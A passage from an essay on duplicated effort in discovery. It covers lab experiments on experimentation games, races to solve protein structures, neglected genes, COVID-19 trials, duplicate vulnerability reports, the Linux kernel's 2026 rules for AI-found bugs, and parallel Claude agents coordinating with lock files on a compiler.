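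In half of the groups, everyone's risky option was of the same quality, so each person's successes and failures were informative for the whole group. Someone acting alone should keep trying the risky option until the chance that it is good falls to 23%, which takes about two minutes without a success. A coordinator would keep a pair trying until the chance fell to 10%, because each attempt informs two people. In equilibrium, nobody keeps trying once the chance is below 23%, and in some equilibria people start taking turns well before that.

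| Expected points per person | Groups of two | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1,715 | 1,775 |
| Best equilibrium | 1,699 | 1,735 |
| Equilibria in which people take turns | 1,688–1,691 | 1,714–1,721 |
| Everyone learns only from their own attempts | 1,621 | 1,621 |

The predicted loss from waiting is therefore only 1% to 3% of the total, but it is a larger share of what people gain by learning from one another. Pairs are predicted to keep 71% to 83% of that gain, and groups of three 61% to 74%.

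People did wait for their partners to try the risky option. While the chance that it was good was between 23% and about 35%, pairs who could learn from each other spent 51% of their time on it, compared with 78% for people whose partners' results told them nothing. For 63% of the time before the first success, exactly one member of a pair was trying it, compared with 20% when there was nothing to learn. The roles often changed, which looks much more like taking turns than like the best equilibrium, in which everyone tries and then everyone stops. People also held back early on, when they would have gained by trying regardless of what their partners did, so some of the waiting was a mistake.

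Luck made their earnings vary too much to detect a loss of 16 or 27 points from waiting. Pairs who could learn from each other earned 1,236 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,235.

### Teams that try early

Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, found almost the opposite. In the experiment, 384 students played 30 rounds in changing pairs, and a breakthrough by either person paid both €13. In the main version, they worked on one joint project, which had a 50% chance of being good. Each person could put any percentage of a €2 budget into it, and could do so again in a second stage if the first brought no breakthrough. If the project was good, the chance of a breakthrough in each stage was the average of the percentages they put in.

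The theory predicts especially little early effort when partners can see what the other has done, because a high effort that fails is bad news about the project and discourages the partner from trying again. In the experiment, people who could see each other's effort instead put in more, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.058). They did become more pessimistic after a partner's visible effort failed, as the theory assumes, and they expected their partners to react the same way. Brütt's best explanation is that people wanted to set an example and establish a norm of working hard.

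| Joint project | First-stage effort | Second-stage effort | Expected gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, effort hidden | 34% | 65% | €4.1 |
| Observed, effort hidden | 61% | 34% | €3.9 |
| Equilibrium, effort visible | 10% | 77% | €4.0 |
| Observed, effort visible | 71% | 27% | €4.0 |
| Coordinator | 25% | 100% | €4.6 |

The last column follows from Brütt's payoff rules, on the assumption that everyone chose the average effort. (Brütt gives the efficient plan as 100% and then nothing. That would yield €4.50, slightly less than the €4.63 from 25% and then 100%, because moderate effort is cheap and a breakthrough in the first stage saves the cost of the second.)

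Participants tried much harder than predicted in the first stage and much less hard than predicted in the second. These differences roughly cancelled out, so the pairs ended up about where they would have been in equilibrium, 13% to 15% below the coordinator. Brütt's teams overcame free-riding in that they didn't wait for each other, but they hardly gained from it.

When partners worked on separate projects, they put in 50% to 57% in the first stage and about 39% in the second, whereas a coordinator would have asked for 74% and then 100%. On the same assumption, the partners' choices lost about a fifth of the possible gain, compared with the 11% or 12% that would have been lost in equilibrium.

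Brütt's participants were more willing to go first than Hoelzemann and Klein's, probably in part because they shared the payoff from a success. In Hoelzemann and Klein's Sydney experiment, participants kept their own winnings and shared only information about the results.

### Prizes, and what contestants know about each other

A contest organiser can choose who gets the prize and what rivals learn about each other. Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested four combinations of these choices with 56 people in Alaska. Two contestants could each make up to two attempts, paying $6 per attempt, to solve a problem that had an 80% chance of being solvable. The $40 prize went either entirely to the first to succeed or in equal shares to everyone who succeeded on either attempt. The results of the first attempts were either public or private.

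If an attempt at a solvable problem works 75% of the time, two public failures leave only a 20% chance that the problem is solvable. A second attempt is then worth $3.75 on average, less than it costs, so both contestants should give up. If results are private and the prize is shared, a contestant who has failed doesn't know whether the rival succeeded. The rival has a 37.5% chance of having succeeded, and if so, the problem is solvable and half the prize is still available. A second attempt is now worth about $8, so the contestant should try again.

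Participants roughly followed the theory, making a second attempt 60 percentage points more often under private results and a shared prize than under public results and a single winner. When each attempt had only a 25% chance of success, the theory predicted the reverse, but there was hardly any difference. That prediction was weak because a second attempt cost $6 and was worth $6.06 under one set of rules and $5.86 under the other. With public results and a shared prize, people often copied a rival who had already succeeded, although a second solution was useless to the organiser.

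Deck and Kimbrough conclude that private results and a shared prize encourage the most innovation. They assume that the organiser cares first about getting a solution and only then about the cost. A coordinator who counted both would choose differently. Suppose a solution is worth $40 and an attempt at a solvable problem works 75% of the time. The coordinator would have one person try, and the other only if the first failed:

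| | Chance of a solution | Average number of attempts | Expected value minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator: one attempt at a time | 75% | 1.4 | $21.60 |
| Both try once, then stop (predicted for public results, single winner) | 75% | 2 | $18.00 |
| Both try, and anyone who fails tries again (predicted for private results, shared prize) | 80% | 2.8 | $15.08 |

The contest that encourages the most attempts is the most wasteful of the three when a solution is worth $40. It beats the contest with a single winner and public results only if a solution is worth more than about $102, because it costs an extra $4.80 and raises the chance of success by less than 5 percentage points.

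## Field measurements in science and medicine

Outside the laboratory, nobody can calculate what a coordinator would achieve. Finding the best assignment of biologists to proteins, for example, would require knowing the value of solving each protein, each team's chance of solving it, and which teams had already tried and given up. Field studies therefore compare what scientists do with a benchmark, such as the behavior of scientists with different incentives or an efficient strategy in a model. The choice of benchmark largely determines what kind of waste a study can detect.

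### Races to solve protein structures

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes. Structural biologists work out these shapes, mostly by growing protein crystals and passing X-rays through them. Each project has one right answer, and most journals require authors to deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive's dates show when two teams were working on the same protein, even if one of them never published.

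Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 proteins whose structures were new to the archive. They estimated how attractive each project had looked at the start by predicting its paper's citation rank over three years from facts such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. This predicted rank, which they call the project's potential, is a rough guide because it explains only 18% of the variation in actual ranks.

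Protein-structure projects at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to involve a race between teams than projects at the 10th percentile (roughly 10% against 6%). Teams finished the high-potential projects two and a half months sooner, and the structures were about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower in quality. Quality here means how much detail the X-ray data show and how well the protein model fits them, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the topic.

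Hill and Stein attribute the quality gap to scientists rushing when they fear a rival. Adjusting for protein size, in case important proteins are harder to solve, reduced the gap by only a tenth. For a stronger test, they used structural-genomics groups as a stand-in for a coordinator. These publicly funded consortia aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have less reason to care about being first.

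| High-potential projects compared with low-potential ones | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two columns to competition. They think the difference probably understates the effect of competition, because the consortia may care a little about priority too.

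In a survey experiment, 309 structural biologists imagined having early results on a project. Those told that a rival was very likely planned to finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely planned to take 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks. Scientists in nine other fields gave similar answers about time. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and the survey measured plans rather than behaviour. But because the scientists were assigned to the groups at random, the difference can't be explained by competitive projects being harder.

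### What the rush costs

Rushed work wastes effort when the next scientist can't continue from where the first one stopped. Structural biologists rarely can, because a sharper structure usually needs a new crystal and a new experiment. In Hill and Stein's example, a biologist could spend a year on a good structure or six months on a rough one. If she chooses the rough one and someone else then spends a year on the good one, the two have spent eighteen months to get a structure she could have produced in twelve.

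Later teams' repeat structures closed about three-quarters of the gap between the original quality and the quality that Hill and Stein would expect from the consortia. The first improvement came after 3.1 years on average. Depending on what counts as a repeat, there were between 19,000 and 55,000, which at $120,000 each cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Hill and Stein offer this as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

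Even the lower figure may be too high, because it counts every repeat that improved on an earlier structure as a result of racing. X-ray equipment got better over the decades, so scientists would have redone some structures anyway. A first structure can also make the second one cheaper, as Hill and Stein acknowledge. And in their example the rough structure comes out six months sooner, which has some value to anyone waiting for it.

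The consortia show how carefully a coordinator's staff might work on a given protein, but not which proteins a coordinator would choose. The consortia's proteins had an average of 2.2 earlier papers, against 6.7 for those of other laboratories, but nobody has measured whether this was a better choice. The study therefore provides much evidence about haste but little about crowding, which is the waste in the coverage model.

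### How much credit the second team gets

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races in which both teams had deposited their structures in the archive before either structure became public. Neither team could have copied the other, and each would have finished without the other. About 5% of all projects were in such a race, and the losing projects made up 2.5% of the total. These figures understate duplication because they omit teams that gave up before depositing a structure.

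The losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the winning team's, or 44% of the pair's total. Most of the gap came from where the papers were published. Losing papers were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and among papers in the same journal the citation gap was only 4%.

| | First team's share of credit | Second team's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-sharing rule | 50% | 50% |
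| Average race | 56% | 44% |
| Well-known laboratory beats a little-known one | 65% | 35% |
| Little-known laboratory beats a well-known one | 46% | 54% |
| What surveyed biologists expect | 71% | 29% |
| Winner takes all | 100% | 0% |

Winners came from top-50 universities more often than losers (28% against 22%), which may explain a little of the penalty, although Hill and Stein adjust for this difference.

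In the average race, the split of credit is much closer to equal than to winner-takes-all. The split affects how hard rivals race, but it matters less for crowding. Two equally fast rivals each expect half of the total credit however it is split, and the number of people drawn to a problem depends on that total.

Suppose a paper with no rival would get 100 citations. If two rival papers get 56 and 44, the equal-sharing model fits well, and the limit of 2 on the price of anarchy is plausible. If they get 100 and 79, the second paper's share is still 44%, but each rival expects almost as much as a sole finder would get, which is close to the case in which Carmon and colleagues found no limit on the waste. Hill and Stein's percentages are consistent with both cases, and telling them apart would require knowing how many citations the winner would have received without a rival.

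Reputation makes credit unequal, and Kleinberg and Oren proved that sufficiently unequal credit leads people to spread out. If a well-known and a little-known laboratory each win half of their races, the well-known one can expect about 60% of the credit. This advantage is tiny compared with the ratio of 160,000 to 1 in the earlier example of Kleinberg and Oren's proof. If Ada is well known and Ben is not, Ben can expect 4.05 by joining her on the item worth 10, still slightly more than the 4 he would earn elsewhere.

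Scientists act on the credit they expect, and they are too pessimistic about being scooped. The 822 biologists who answered a survey estimated a 27% chance of being scooped between submission and publication, while the estimate from the archive is 3%. They expected whoever was scooped to get 59% fewer citations. This pessimism could make them rush more than the true rewards justify, but it could also lead some of them to avoid crowded problems.

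Some journals now promise to treat recently scooped papers like any others. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* supports this with a simulation in which rewarding priority gradually shrinks the samples scientists use, and rewarding second finishers more reduces the harm. In the coverage model, however, a bigger reward for coming second makes joining a crowd more attractive, so a reform that improves the quality of each project could worsen the choice of projects.

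### Mapping the links between molecules

In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) studied the choice of projects directly by analysing millions of articles published over 30 years. They treated biomedical chemistry as a network of molecules whose links scientists gradually discover. Scientists mostly explored around molecules that were already central to the network. This preference grew stronger over time, according to the science writer Philip Ball in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*.

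Rzhetsky and colleagues use a more efficient strategy for uncovering the same network as a stand-in for the coordinator. They measured each strategy by the number of experiments it needs to find a given share of the links known today. By this measure, scientists' actual strategy was slow, especially in mature fields, where the researchers recommend taking more risks and repeating less.

Repetition wastes more effort as a field matures. Suppose there are 1,000 possible experiments, few of them reveal a link, and nobody publishes failures, so scientists pick at random without knowing what others have tried. They need about 690 experiments to find half of the links, compared with 500 if they shared a complete record. To find 90% of the links, they need about 2,300 instead of 900, because most of their later choices repeat earlier experiments.

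Ball also recommends the obvious remedy, publishing every result. In the simulation of competing scientists, however, large rewards for negative results encouraged smaller samples, so an inexpensive shared record of failures might work better than rewards for them.

The main weakness of the network study is that it counts every link equally. A link to a molecule that matters in many diseases may be worth dozens of links between obscure molecules, so scientists who cover fewer links don't necessarily produce less value. The network also contains only links that cautious scientists found, so a bolder strategy gets no credit for finding links that nobody looked for. The result is good evidence that scientists could have mapped the known network with fewer experiments, but weaker evidence that they chose the wrong experiments.

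In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), James Evans, one of the study's researchers, suggests making research less conservative by rewarding whole groups, as the industrial laboratory Bell Labs once did, or by funding people instead of projects. A scientist with several projects could then take risks on a few of them. Both ideas resemble the solution in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, where somebody who owned a whole problem would hire the right number of people to work on it.

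### Genes that few people study

Biologists have had a full, nearly fixed list of human genes to choose from for about two decades, yet they concentrate on a small part of it. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that the 16% of genes that scientists had written about by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

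Signs that a gene is important stand in for the coordinator's judgement. One is that people rarely carry a broken copy of the gene, which suggests that the body needs it. Another is that genome-wide studies link the gene to a disease or other trait. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely to show such signs as the least-studied ones, but they received 13 times as much attention.

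The size of this mismatch is hard to interpret. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's basic model, people crowd onto problems in proportion to the problems' value, and the best allocation is more even than that. If the most-studied genes were three to five times as valuable, 13 times the attention would be more than even credit-seekers would give them. But a gene's chance of showing a sign of importance is not the same as its value. A gene can also involve many problems, so a thousand papers on it may answer a thousand different questions.

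Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays*, looked for the point at which scientists drop neglected genes. They used experiments that test thousands of genes at once, so the genes flagged by those experiments serve as the benchmark here. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a change in at least one experiment. These genes were about as well studied as genes in general, but the studies' titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them, which were much better studied than the rest. No abstract has room for thousands of genes, but a neutral choice would not have favoured well-studied ones so strongly. Later papers that cited these studies mostly repeated the pattern.

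Fear of losing credit is a poor explanation for why researchers neglect less-studied genes. Since 2001, papers on these genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones, though studies that test many genes at once showed no significant difference. If researchers cared only about credit, they would move to the neglected genes until the advantage disappeared. However, these figures cover only published papers, and a project on an obscure gene may be more likely to fail before it produces one.

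Other explanations have more support. Stoeger and colleagues predicted the number of papers about a gene quite well from physical and biological properties such as its length and its activity in various tissues. Adding the number of papers on related genes in animals such as mice and flies raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Richardson and colleagues tested 45 proposed factors and found that 33 were associated with which genes researchers highlighted. Among the yes-or-no factors, the most informative was whether a standard catalogue offered a plasmid, a ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with the gene.

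*Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that neglected genes tend to have evolved more recently and to be active in fewer tissues, which makes them harder to study with standard methods. A coordinator would take this into account and might delay work on a valuable gene that is hard to study. But neglect causes some of the difficulty, because nobody makes tools for genes that nobody studies. A laboratory that built the tools would help all the others but might get little credit.

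### Covid-19 trials

At first, the urgency of the COVID-19 pandemic did little to change these habits in the study of genes. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that early papers on the disease ignored the human genes that genome-wide data had linked to it, unless scientists had already studied those genes heavily for other reasons. It was too early to know which of the genes mattered.

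Treatment trials are the closest thing to a natural comparison between coordinated and uncoordinated work. Doctors around the world started trials quickly, and many chose the same drugs. In July 2020 the health news site STAT counted about 1,200 registered trials. One in six tested the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, and 39% planned to enrol fewer than 100 patients. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration reported in 2021 that only about 5% of nearly 2,900 trial arms were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer. (An arm is a group of patients who receive the same treatment.)

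The RECOVERY trial serves here as a stand-in for the coordinator. Researchers at Oxford started it in March 2020 in hospitals across Britain. Doctors randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several drugs, so the drugs could share one comparison group. Within three months, the trial showed that hydroxychloroquine didn't reduce deaths and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, did. Among about 6,400 patients, 22.9% of those on dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those on usual care alone.

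Small trials could hardly have detected a difference of this size:

| Patients in the trial | Chance of a clear benefit if the drug works as well as dexamethasone | Chance of a clear benefit if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 2.5% |
| 4,000 | 54% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 2.5% |

The table assumes two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With forty teams each running a 100-patient trial, about two would report a clear benefit if the drug worked and about one if it didn't, so a reader would learn very little from counting the successes.

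If the forty teams had randomised their patients, measured the same outcomes and pooled their data, they would have had a trial of 4,000, so testing the same drug forty times was not in itself the mistake. In 2021, Cathrine Axfors and colleagues pooled 28 randomised trials of the two malaria drugs. About two-thirds of the 10,319 patients came from two trials, RECOVERY and the World Health Organization's Solidarity trial. The other 26 trials averaged fewer than 150 patients each.

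RECOVERY is a useful stand-in for a coordinator because it was a real trial, so its results already reflect the effort that coordination takes. However, it is a favourable example because it had the support of a national health service. Its organisers knew no more than anyone else about which drugs would work. Like the crowd, they tried hydroxychloroquine, which failed, but they learned this quickly and could move new patients to other treatments. The 5% figure somewhat overstates the waste, because some small trials are meant only to test safety or find a dose, and a share of trial arms is not a share of patients.

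### When overlap is worth having

One reply to all these studies is that science needs overlap. A second team may succeed where the first fails, catch its mistakes or try a better method. To tell useful overlap from waste, a study has to estimate what the extra effort added and what it would have added elsewhere.

This waste is easiest to measure in clinical trials, because researchers can calculate how much each extra patient improves an estimate. RECOVERY estimated the effect of hydroxychloroquine on deaths with a standard error of about 1.36 percentage points, and another trial of 100 patients would have reduced this to 1.35. Those patients could have joined a large trial of an untested drug, so a small hydroxychloroquine trial that began after RECOVERY's result was almost entirely wasted. Checking dexamethasone was more useful, because doctors had more reason to trust one surprising result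 after the World Health Organization pooled seven trials of steroids in critically ill patients in September 2020 and confirmed the benefit.

In structural biology, the value of a second team depends on the stage of the work. Growing a usable crystal is largely a matter of luck, so a second team raises the chance that somebody succeeds. Once a team has its crystal, the rest is fairly predictable, and in Hill and Stein's model a rival then adds nothing. Consistent with this reasoning, structural biologists used to announce when they had crystallised a protein, and others left them to solve its structure, much like the claims in Lampert and colleagues' treasure hunt. This rule broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. Hill and Stein identify when overlap stops being useful, but they don't measure how much it adds before then.

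The chemistry study can count repeated experiments, but its measure assigns no value to confirming a result, so all repetition counts as waste. The work on genes cannot separate useful confirmation from waste, because two papers on the same gene may have nothing else in common.

Rival approaches are harder to value than repeated experiments, because their benefit often appears much later. Evans argues in *A crowded frontier* that findings now circulate so fast that scientists crowd onto the same frontier and imagine the same combinations of ideas. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested a version of this in 16 competitions among data scientists working on difficult statistical problems. They varied how efficiently information spread through each group, and groups with less efficient spread consistently found better solutions. Participants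 switched only to solutions that were better than their own, so in a well-connected group an early good answer could displace approaches that needed more time. This agrees with Nakajima's result that people with different clues can do worse by pooling them. Some of the apparent waste in science may therefore preserve variety that a coordinator would destroy by telling everyone the current best answer.

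## Field observations of bug hunters and teams of software agents

Overlap is easier to count among bug hunters than among scientists, because bug hunters search the same code and developers usually mark the second report of a flaw as a duplicate. The second report adds little, since developers need only one to fix the flaw. The items here are the flaws, and although new versions of a program bring new ones, the code contains a fixed set of findable flaws at any moment.

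### How often two people find the same flaw

Security researchers began to count duplicate discoveries because of an argument over whether to keep flaws secret. In 2004 Eric Rescorla found little sign that searching reduced the number of flaws left in several operating systems. He concluded that the supply was practically endless, so two people would seldom find the same flaw. If that were right, bug hunters would waste almost no effort on overlap. But attackers would also seldom find the flaws that bug hunters had found, and publishing a fix would mostly help attackers by showing them where the flaw was.

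*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) challenged this with evidence that different people often found the same flaw in Microsoft's products within a short time. The sample was only 14 flaws, 7.7% of those in the security bulletins that Ozment examined.

Later studies had more data. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses records of more than 200 flaws that a private group had found and used without telling the software's makers. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) collects more than 2,600 flaws from several makers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) uses the bug trackers of Firefox and of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser.

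| Flaws | Share that somebody else also found |
|---|---|
| Microsoft security bulletins | 7.7% |
| Private group's secret flaws, within a year | 5.7% |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |
| Chromium, stable versions, 2008–2022 | 8.6% |
| Chromium, development versions, 2008–2022 | 4.3% |
| Firefox, stable versions, 2012–2022 | 9.3% |
| Firefox, development versions, 2012–2022 | 12.4% |

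The rates differ partly because people had different amounts of time. The private group kept its flaws secret, so outsiders had years to find them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that outsiders had found under 1% of them after ninety days and 40% over the whole period. (VEP is the US government's process for deciding which flaws to disclose.) Browser developers fix a flaw after the first report, which ends everyone else's chance to find it. Chromium's developers took 12 days on average to fix flaws in development versions, which mostly testers use, and 81 days in the stable versions, which the public uses.

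The estimates also depend on what counts as a duplicate. Herr and his colleagues first relied on the labels in Chromium's tracker. They then learned that many of the "duplicates" came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting a flaw twice (Herr and Schneier 2017, *What You See Is What You Get*). Their first correction put Chrome's duplicate rate at 6% to 9%, and the revised paper three months later put it at 10.8%.

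Counting reports instead of flaws gives a figure closer to the share of effort that was redundant. Atefi and colleagues found that, excluding repeats by the same person, 15% of Chromium's valid reports and 21% of Firefox's were duplicates. But a bug tracker records only successful searches, so it misses the overlap when two people read the same file and find nothing. That kind of overlap may well be the larger part of the waste.

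Duplicates come mostly in the first few days after the original report. Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, while others can stay hidden for a long time. They considered whether hunters were holding back flaws in development versions to report them later for more money, but found no sign that rewards were higher for flaws in stable versions of either browser. Ozment had suggested that a new search technique could also cause bursts of discoveries.

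Hunters also concentrate on some versions of the software. In Chromium, 1,297 outside reporters found flaws in stable versions, but only 198 found flaws in development versions. Atefi and colleagues recommend drawing more hunters to the development versions, where developers can fix a flaw before it reaches the public. This is plausible, though their data can't show how many more flaws the same people would find there.

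Crowding onto easy flaws may waste less than it seems. Finding a flaw is valuable mainly if an attacker would otherwise have found it. Suppose two flaws would each cause 100 of damage in an attacker's hands, and attackers would find the first with probability 50% and the second with probability 2%. Fixing the first is worth 50 and fixing the second is worth 2. If two hunters both report the first, half their effort is redundant, but they lose only about 4% of the achievable value. This reasoning depends on hunters and attackers finding the same flaws easy, which is only partly true. For example, all 37 of the Chromium flaws that attackers are known to have used affected stable versions, compared with 79% of outside reports, though 37 is a small sample.

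### Paying only the first reporter

Many software makers offer bounties for reports of flaws, but they typically pay nothing for a duplicate. This makes the race harsher than the race in structural biology, where the second team still gets about 44% of the citations. It is milder than the sole-finder rule, under which the first finder would also lose the reward if someone else reported the same flaw.

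As in other races, a chance of winning the whole reward draws people to a flaw about as strongly as an equal share of it would. Atefi and colleagues' data fit this. Browser makers pay more for severe flaws, and in both browsers critical flaws were among those that people most often found independently. In Chromium, people also often found the same low-severity flaws independently, probably because many of them are easy to find.

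Bounties also affect how many people take part. Suppose a flaw carries a bounty of $10,000, anyone can find it with $1,000 worth of work, and nobody knows who else is looking. Hunters join as long as they expect to come out ahead, so about ten take part. One collects the bounty and nine send in duplicates. If better tools cut the work to $100, a hundred people take part and 99 send in duplicates. The hunters spend $10,000 altogether in both cases, but the developers have eleven times as many duplicates to read.

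*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) studies the hurdles that bounty platforms set for reporters to deter spam. Its model of a software maker's profits includes a race of this kind. Each hacker's chance of being first depends on their effort relative to everyone else's, and the model also determines how many hackers take part. The chances of being first add up to slightly more than one, a quirk carried over from an earlier model, so the hackers' combined expected winnings are slightly more than the maker would actually pay. This doesn't reverse any of the paper's conclusions.

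A duplicate report wastes the time of the person who reads it as well as the hunter's. If developers can read 40 reports a week and receive 50, of which 10 are duplicates, they will read about 32 new ones if they pick at random. Without the duplicates, they would read 40 new ones. The limit of 2 on the price of anarchy under equal sharing doesn't cover this kind of loss.

### The Linux security list in 2026

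Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, keep a private mailing list for urgent security flaws. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, the kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau said the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the following year that rose to perhaps ten a week, and the increase was all worthless output from AI tools. Since the start of 2026 the list had received five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to deal with them. The list was also receiving duplicate reports every day, from people who had found the same bug with the same or slightly different tools. Tarreau said this had never happened before.

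In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a public discussion from the end of April, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Another participant argued that people who ask a language model similar questions should expect similar answers. If so, bug hunters who rely on the same model are much like searchers whose clues come from a common source.

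The growth in the number of reports could explain much of the rise in duplicates, though, even if reporters became no more alike. Duplicates come from pairs of reports, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of reports. Fifty reports in a week make about 1,225 pairs. If one duplicate turns up each day, about one pair in 175 describes the same bug. At the old rate of two or three reports a week, the same odds would have produced about one duplicate a year, which a maintainer could easily forget.

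Bug reporters do seem to be concentrating on certain bugs. In August, Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) reported Kroah-Hartman's figure for recorded vulnerabilities per version. If reporters had been drawing at random from 2,000 equally findable flaws, 50 reports a week would have produced less than one duplicate a week instead of seven. Using similar tools would cause this concentration, but so would differences in how hard the flaws are to find, and we can't separate the two effects using the maintainers' accounts.

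In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" in bug reports because many people were running the same tools and finding the same bugs (Torvalds 2026, *Linux 7.1-rc4*). He said the list that received the reports had become almost unmanageable, and people spent their time forwarding messages or replying that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier. He added that privacy made the duplication worse because reporters couldn't see what others had already sent.

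Torvalds, Tarreau and Kroah-Hartman did not give a count of duplicates. They see the duplicate reports, but not the hours that hunters spend or the parts of the kernel that nobody examines.

### Making claims visible

That month, the developers changed the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* to require anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public. The stated reason is that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Reporters must still withhold the code that triggers the bug, but maintainers can ask for it privately.

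A public report works as a claim. Once Ada has posted a bug, Ben can check the list and see that his report would add nothing. The exclusive digging rights in Lampert and colleagues' treasure hunt were also claims, as were the announcements that structural biologists used to make when they had crystallised a protein. But those were meant to keep rivals away from work that was still to be done. Ada's report appears only after she has found the bug, and by then Ben may have found it too. The rule saves maintainers from reading duplicates and hunters from writing the same fix twice, but it does much less to stop people from searching the same code. To prevent that, hunters would have to announce where they were about to look.

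Attackers can also read the public list. The developers reply that public reporting gives up little secrecy, because if several people find a bug on the same day, an attacker has probably found it too, and delaying the fix "would protect nobody". This argument is strong for bugs that a common tool finds in an afternoon but weaker for a bug that took an expert weeks of work with some help from AI. The rule treats both the same way.

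Tarreau rewrote the guide again in November, according to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). For a bug found with AI, reporters now send the fix and a description of it to the public lists, and send the full report privately to the maintainers with a pointer to the fix. First-time reporters must send a single report and wait until somebody confirms it is in good shape before sending more, according to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026).

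These demands also make it more expensive to take part. In the example of the $10,000 bounty, a hundred people look for a flaw that costs $100 to find. If each also had to write and test a fix at a cost of $400, only about 20 would join, and there would be 19 duplicates instead of 99. Torvalds had asked for something similar in May, when he told people reporting bugs to create a patch and add value to what the AI had produced. Because someone who has found a serious flaw but can't write kernel code may keep quiet if a fix is required, the guide welcomes fixes without requiring them.

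The maintainers can also discourage work on items that aren't worth anything. The guide tells people not to send private reports about files that nobody has changed for over a year and that have a single maintainer, such as drivers for very old hardware, because hardly anyone still uses them. Kroah-Hartman went further with one old driver, removing it from the kernel after a series of AI-found bugs. A count of neglected files would have included that driver, although neglecting it did little harm.

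It is too early to say whether the rules have reduced duplication, and Rudra expects this to become clear after a few more releases. Many reporters may not have followed the May version, since two other official documents still directed people to the private list until November. Tarreau suspected that this was why so many had plainly never read the guide. The November text also repeats the sentence about bugs surfacing on the same day, though perhaps only because nobody had reason to change it.

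Torvalds has since wondered, in November, whether the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked*, 2026). In one part of the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*). If the number of reports does fall, duplicates will fall faster. Half as many reports would make a quarter as many pairs, so duplicates could drop by three-quarters even if the new rules had no effect. Judging the rules would require counts of both duplicates and reports from before and after the change.

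### Sixteen agents and one bug

Workers who share a goal can end up on the same item, just as rival bug hunters can. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a February 2026 project at the AI company Anthropic. Sixteen software agents, all unsupervised copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6, worked on a compiler intended to build the Linux kernel. A compiler is a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the kernel, at a cost of just under $20,000.

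No agent coordinated the others. Each usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem and claimed it by writing a small text file, called a lock, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same problem, the system that stored their shared code accepted the first claim and made the second agent choose something else. This is the kind of queue that would give Ada and Ben different roles, and it takes almost no resources to run.

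Letting the agents choose their own tasks worked well while there were plenty of separate problems. Early on, hundreds of tests failed for different reasons, and each agent took a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different small open-source program to compile. Then they started on the kernel, which is one huge task. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini writes that having 16 agents didn't help, because each was stuck on the same task.

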